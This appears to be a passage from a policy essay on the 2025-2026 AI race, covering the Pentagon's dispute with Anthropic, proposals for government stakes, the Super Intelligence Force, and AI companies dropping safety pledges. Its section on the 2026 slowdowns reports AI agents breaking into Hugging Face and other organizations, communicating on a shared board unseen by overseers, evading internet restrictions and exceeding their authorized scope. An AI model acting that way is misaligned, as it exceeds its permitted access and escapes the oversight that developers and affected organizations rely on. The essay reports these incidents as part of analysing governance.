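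The government can't easily do without the company, however. Anthropic's cyber model, Claude Mythos 5.2, became available in December to vetted public-sector security teams through a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some organizations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The count is self-reported, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were. A company whose product few others can match keeps some power to refuse, as the theories about whose cooperation rulers need would predict. That power would shrink once a rival's model caught up.

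The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Voters elect the president, not the head of an AI company, so a private firm that decides which lawful operations may go ahead is exercising power nobody gave it. OpenAI is more deferential, and said in a July statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast that companies should help inform decisions about military use but "not make them alone". The best answer to the Pentagon's argument is that laws should set the limits, which Amodei also wants. But Congress has passed no law against the two uses Anthropic objected to, so for now a supplier's contract may be the only limit on them.

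OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it punished Anthropic for requesting. OpenAI's terms may leave more to the department's judgement, or the dispute may have been less about the limits than about who would enforce them and how publicly Anthropic defended them. Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to tell.

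In November the administration publicly endorsed something close to one of Anthropic's limits. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump can evidently accept the principle when he adopts it himself. He could also abandon it without asking anyone, whereas Anthropic's clause would have let the company object.

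The court treated Claude's refusal as evidence of risk, which is a bad sign for another safeguard, AI that declines unlawful orders. The refusal concerned researchers' questions, not an unlawful command. But if any refusal can mark a supplier as unreliable, developers who want defence contracts will train their models to refuse less. Congress could prevent this by making refusal of certain orders a requirement for military AI.

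### Public stakes in AI companies

Nationalization became an ordinary topic in the industry during the Anthropic dispute. Futurism reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned that the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took everyone's white-collar jobs and also snubbed the military. Musk replied "Good point" on social media. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this was not very likely on the current path. On the podcast *Hard Fork*, Kevin Roose worried that the country was living through an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

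Karp's company sells software to the military, so he gains when other firms feel obliged to cooperate. His remark also shows how nationalization can work as a threat. A company that expects a takeover if it refuses may give the government what it wants, so the government gains much of the control that ownership would give it without buying shares or asking Congress for money.

In June 2026 Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, and called the idea "a partnership with the American public". The news site NOTUS reported that top officials had begun talking with the companies about the government buying shares. Earlier that week Senator Bernie Sanders had announced plans for a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Trump said his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far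 apart". OpenAI has reportedly offered a 5% stake.

A 5% stake would normally give the government a share of the profits but little control, unless the shares carried special voting rights. A tax paid in stock on the scale Sanders proposes could make the public the largest owner of the three companies. Whether this spread or concentrated power would depend on who voted the shares. A fund with independent trustees and open accounts would give the public an extra check on the companies. If the president's appointees voted the shares, he would gain control that he now has to bargain for.

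Neither Sanders nor Trump relied mainly on the race to justify public stakes in AI companies. Sanders argued that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity, and Trump spoke of sharing the gains. The administration had already bought shares in Intel and the mining company MP Materials in 2025. It wanted a domestic supply of chips and minerals, partly because of China, but those companies don't build advanced AI models. The government could therefore take stakes in AI companies even without an AI race. Selling the shares later would be legally simple but politically hard once their dividends paid for something people liked.

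Even a small stake might weaken government oversight, since a government that profits from a company has less reason to regulate it strictly. It could also hurt the country's position abroad. Buntz reports that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote on LinkedIn that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the American government, and compared such a company to Huawei. Simon Koser, who runs product development at an AI startup, expected European firms and governments to feel more comfortable with Mistral, a French developer, as AI became a matter of national security. If they are right, state ownership would make the United States less likely to win the race and less appealing to other countries if it did, and allies would be less willing to join the coalition of democracies that Amodei wants.

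### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The official definition covers the same technologies as before, so in government documents "super intelligence" now includes systems far short of the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner expects. The same day, Trump signed a safety accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026), and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

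Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its vice chairs are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an under secretary from the Pentagon and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult groups including consumers, religious organizations and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

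The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. It adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological threats and other dual uses, and control of AI models. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulation. That would put the deadline around early February 2027, though the charter allows an extension.

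Two months of work have produced meetings, a commissioned study and a timetable. Members of the Force met the companies again on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, including checks that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. They also "will aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by that date.

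These arrangements are modelled on the rules that protect investors from accounting fraud. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a public company in the United States must have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. But laws back those rules, and executives who sign false accounts can go to prison. An AI company that broke the Accord would face the president's displeasure, which he could direct at firms he disliked while sparing those he favoured. The auditors would also work for the companies they inspect. The arrangements are still better than nothing for catching a single company's mistakes, because an outside auditor may find what managers missed.

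The government would probably have set up the Force, or something like it, without a race. In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had broken into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Any government would have wanted to respond. The race influenced the form of the response more than the decision to make one. Trump gave the Force the task of keeping America in the lead, and he has repeatedly argued that binding international rules would hold the country back against China. He or his successor could dissolve the Force at will.

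Putting the intelligence chief in charge makes AI look like a security problem and brings its oversight closer to people who work in secret. But the Force is very different from the Manhattan Project, since it has no laboratories and builds no models, and nobody has suggested that the companies merge. So far officials have mostly asked the companies to supervise themselves, whereas Aschenbrenner predicted a sudden government takeover.

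### Checks that have held

States kept passing AI laws, and the threat of federal lawsuits evidently did not deter the largest ones. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, about a week after Trump's order against state laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, though the law does not address the most powerful systems. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The company called the case unfair.

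OpenAI had also shifted its position. In October it told California's governor that it supported a requirement for effective shutdown controls and annual independent audits. The state's market is so large that a company can't easily leave it, and a rule that applies to every competitor is less of a burden on each of them than acting alone.

Federal agencies have kept some independence. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. Its chair now helps lead a Force whose aim is to keep America ahead, so an investigation that slowed an American company would put his two roles in conflict. That is a reason to worry about later inquiries, though it doesn't show that he has dropped any.

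Voters supplied the strongest check. In November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. He expects the new majorities to investigate the companies' dealings with Trump. From January 2027 they can call witnesses, demand documents and refuse funding. They can't easily repeal an executive order, because the president can veto their bills. The result also fits Myrick's finding that warnings about China don't change the hostility between the parties.

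All these checks worked on decisions that became public. Reporters learned of the calls that stopped the May order, and Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic himself. Legislators and judges will not be able to respond to unpublished reports on what the NSA finds in a new model.

### A president who wanted more power anyway

Trump has tested the limits of his office in many areas unrelated to AI. In 2025 he issued orders against law firms that had worked for his opponents, fired officials whom Congress had tried to protect from removal, and imposed tariffs under an emergency law until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not allow them. The treatment of Anthropic, as the California judge saw it, resembles that of the law firms. Someone could have predicted from this record that he would punish a contractor who defied him in public, even without an AI race.

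Biden also wanted to stay ahead of China, and restricted its access to advanced chips. But in 2023 he used the Defense Production Act to make companies report safety tests of their most powerful models, whereas the same rivalry led Trump to ask AI companies for less information. Both presidents stretched executive power to do this. In Biden's case, a law from the Korean War was a surprising basis for requiring AI safety reports.

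Trump's own choices have also been mixed. He gave up the 90-day review, which gave his officials more power over the companies, when industry leaders invoked China. A president bent on control would have kept it. The race seems to have had more effect where it helped companies escape rules than where the government tried to command a company.

This president would have the same ambitions without the race, so only part of the damage counts towards the premium loss. The race's share looks fairly small so far. It consists of a shorter review, some of the pressure on Anthropic, and an attack on state laws, though states have largely ignored the attack. Almost all of this can be reversed. The exception is a court precedent, which judges may yet overturn.

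But the two explanations can reinforce each other. A race speeds up the development of AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials, and it gives a president a respectable reason to want them under his command. Those systems would be more dangerous under a leader who resents limits. A low estimate of the damage in 2025–2026 is therefore weak evidence of how much damage such a leader might do with much more capable AI.

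### China, and talks between the racers

The Chinese government acquired its powers over AI companies without needing a race. Since 2023, companies there that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass security reviews and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". State bodies also hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with rights such as a seat on the board. The equity stakes American officials are discussing would be a milder form of this. The Chinese government has used the race to steer companies towards Chinese chips, but it is hard to identify a check on its power that competition with America removed, because so few existed.

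In public, Xi has been more supportive of AI regulation than Trump, the reverse of what one might expect. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". Xi had called in the summer for more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control. He told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His support for rules is little evidence of support for political freedom, since monitoring AI also helps a ruling party monitor the people who use it. But if he means it, the United States may have more room to slow down than its leaders assume.

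The United States and China have also held talks on AI. In September they agreed on a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and in November they reached an understanding about military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both governments' accounts of the November meeting. Bessent said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had proposed working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

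Nothing agreed so far tests Aschenbrenner's objection that rivals would cheat on a treaty, because a statement about human involvement includes no inspections and requires little of either side. Even a modest exchange of information makes officials nervous. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works on national security at OpenAI, urged American negotiators in November to "be very aware" of what they could expect in return for what they shared. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions mass surveillance, the other use of AI that Anthropic had tried to rule out.

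## What the race has changed in AI companies

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Choices like that lead some people to hope that one AI company will beat the others. Their reason for preferring that company rests largely on its promises, such as to stop if a model becomes too dangerous or to stay out of weapons. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made such promises years ago. Between February 2025 and April 2026, Google and Anthropic withdrew theirs, and OpenAI left its promise out of a new statement of principles.

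### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. It also argued in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, which gave it a reason to keep racing.

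OpenAI cited the promise again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), together with a cap on what its shareholders could earn. The cap was meant to remove the incentive to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. OpenAI dropped it in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the board. In December 2024, OpenAI had justified the plan by saying that other companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

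*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the restructuring to the removal of the word "safely" from the company's mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reports that the 2024 version cut the statement from several sentences to one, which says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had already described its mission in almost the same words in its 2018 charter, so this change is less serious than it looks. The loss of the profit cap matters more, because shareholders now have more to gain if OpenAI takes a risk.

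Altman (2026) set out a new list of commitments in *Our principles* that April. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. But he doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and he no longer offers to let anyone else finish first. He promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, yet gives no reason for leaving out that offer.

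A possible reason appears in a blog post by Altman that Euronews (2026) quotes. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wanted "no one to have the ring". If any single winner is dangerous, spreading the technology widely is a better plan than helping a rival to win, and it also benefits a company that sells the technology.

How much was lost when OpenAI dropped the pledge depends on how likely the company was to keep it. The pledge was never tested, and it would have required OpenAI to give up just when success was near. Anyone who always doubted that OpenAI would keep it should count the loss as small.

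### Google's promise about weapons

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, after thousands of employees objected to Project Maven. It dropped both promises on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced Google's new principles, two executives wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead it. They did not mention the old promises. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the closest they came was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly. When a reporter asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to the same post (Fortune, 2025).

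Google gave the national race as its reason for ending its ban on weapons work, but ending the ban doesn't bring AGI any sooner. It lets Google sell to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Someone who wants the United States to win may see that as a gain, because the American military gets better AI. But it removes the reason some people had for preferring Google to other companies, which was that it stayed out of weapons.

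Google's return to military work also began well before 2025. Markey's letter cites a 2021 Wired article whose headline described Google as cosying up to the Pentagon. The contracts were worth having whatever China did, so Google may have used the race as a respectable explanation for a decision it would have made anyway. The company retained a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

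### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' capabilities outpace the safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

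Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but laboratory studies that might show whether they could help someone make a weapon took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Some safeguards, including protection against the most capable state hackers, were more than any single company could provide. And the federal government had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

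Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the problem one of collective action, because if the company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before it faced the pressure it feared. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

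Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model powerful enough to double the speed of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then match their precautions before continuing. It makes no promise to delay in a race, where a less careful rival is close behind.

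The new policy also adds checks. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in certain cases. If the company wants to go ahead with a risky model partly because others are doing the same, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, which the chief executive and one other officer would normally make. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the section on competitors.

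Zvi Mowshowitz reports, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any company's safety commitments. Anthropic's argument is still serious, because it is the case for racing applied to a single firm. If a pause would cut its chance of leading from 30% to 20%, then by a simple calculation staying in the race is worthwhile as long as it destroys less than a third of whatever makes Anthropic better than its rivals, which included the promise to pause.

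The policy has also changed Anthropic's competitors for the better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require something like them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that it could set the same example from second place.

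If AI companies all drop their safeguards at about the same time, comparing one with another can hide the damage, as it can with rival countries.

### What outsiders can see

People outside a company can judge its promises only if they know what it is doing. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI developers on 100 points of disclosure, such as the data behind a model and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the previous year the French developer Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

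Transparency has probably fallen less than the average score suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set a higher standard than before, and only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. It also scored four companies for the first time, all of them poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine averaged about 49.

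Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressure on the whole industry. But IBM, which scored a record 95, and the other two top scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and are not leading contenders to build AGI. The seven companies in the middle, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36. Racing could explain the difference, but so could the demands of business customers.

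AI companies also now publish less of their research. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Even when a company sincerely withholds its methods for safety, doing so also keeps them from rivals.

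A company can also keep a whole model to itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against this in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to speed up its own research. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, without help from the many other scientists who might notice their mistakes. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously and how to use the system.

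The main objection to openness is that it would tell rivals what is possible and make them hurry. But a company could publish what its best system can do, and how it behaved in tests, without explaining how to build it. Anthropic partly commits to this. If it starts using a model internally that poses significantly more risk than its public ones, it promises to publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. This covers any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic itself decides when a model qualifies.

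### The strongest models and the people who control them

In 2026 companies began to reserve their strongest models for selected users. Only vetted security teams can use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

There are good safety reasons to restrict access to some models. A model that finds thousands of software flaws can help criminals as easily as defenders, so giving it to defenders first lets them fix the flaws. A company that restricted a model only for safety would probably let independent researchers test it and widen access as the danger fell. A company that wanted to protect its lead would keep the model from competitors and use it to build its next model. Companies can do both at once, and outsiders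 see the same restriction.

The second motive is becoming more important because AI now does much of the work at AI companies. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI was producing most of the code at the major companies. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate. A company with a restricted model can therefore pull further ahead of everyone who has only the public version.

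It also needs fewer people, which weakens the kind of protest that Google's employees made over Project Maven. To prevent insiders from misusing such systems, Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry build controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules. Anthropic has not committed itself to that standard, but it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the records for misconduct.

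### The slowdowns of 2026

Employees still had some influence in July 2026, when a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called on the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, people were already arguing about the letter when news came out that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI noticed only after the break-in that the agents had also been using a shared message board for months. Several companies then slowed some of their work.

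| 2026 | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organizations during faulty tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Its agents had got around internet restrictions and probed government websites |
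| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The first three steps followed incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that cared only about profit might also have paused, since break-ins lead to lawsuits and frighten customers. The pauses show that the companies could still respond to bad news, which is one of the things people value in the side they hope will win. But Anthropic originally promised to stop before a model became too capable for its safeguards, and these pauses came after safeguards had failed.

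OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution, because the company acted on its own tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved a public release planned for October. It gave up sales, although a model that exceeds its instructions would have been hard to sell to businesses. Shelving a release also keeps the model inside the company, which widens the gap between what OpenAI has and what the public can see.

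Anthropic's decision to postpone the start of pretraining from November to January is the strongest evidence that it kept its values. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, more than 100 other employees were following, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Unless one of the two situations in its policy applied, Anthropic did more than it had promised.

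The delay was also a fairly small sacrifice. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic's main rival had paused work too. Eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, the company had raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for the listing. Warnings about a product's power can attract investors, and companies that help to write the rules may find them easier to follow than newcomers do. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the two companies have to gain.

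AI companies may benefit from the regulation they ask for and still be sincere. Some of what Amodei asks for would hurt Anthropic considerably. He wants a regulator with the power to ban the release of a dangerous model, and he opposes the broad federal override of state AI laws that most of the industry wants. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discusses whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a dangerous model, and Amodei has concluded that only a law can ensure that they all do.

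In September Anthropic also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn what an internal model does without revealing its design to competitors, which would partly address Kokotajlo's worry. But this is another voluntary promise, and it will matter most if the evaluators can publish findings that the company would like to hide.

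The rivals have also begun to cooperate. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). This brings them slightly closer to the spirit of OpenAI's 2018 charter, though none of the three has offered to stop competing and help another.

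### China, commercial rivals and profit

Only Google cited the national race as a direct reason for dropping a promise. Anthropic's policy mentions other AI developers but doesn't name China or any other country as a competitor. OpenAI defended its new structure by pointing to other companies' spending. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents suggest that commercial rivalry is the main pressure on them.

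The national race affected Anthropic indirectly. The company said it could not hold itself to stricter rules than its competitors, and the federal government did not impose similar rules on them, partly because it was worried about American competitiveness. A government less afraid of China might have passed a safety law in time for Anthropic to keep its original promise without falling behind.

The wish for profit is harder to identify because no company offers it as a reason. One clue is whether a change helps a company keep pace in the race or only makes it richer. Dropping the pause promise helps Anthropic keep up with its rivals. Dropping the weapons pledge opens a market to Google but does little to speed up its research, so profit is a better explanation than the reason Google gave. OpenAI's uncapped shares do both, since they help pay for more computing power and let investors earn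 unlimited returns.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the rivalry between countries as one reason to build AI, because he thinks that not building it would either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. But he blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" on safety. If he is right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself restore the promises, because American companies would still be racing one another. A law that bound all of them would remove much of the commercial pressure, but the campaign against California's SB 1047 and the shortened federal review suggest that fear of China makes such a law harder to pass.
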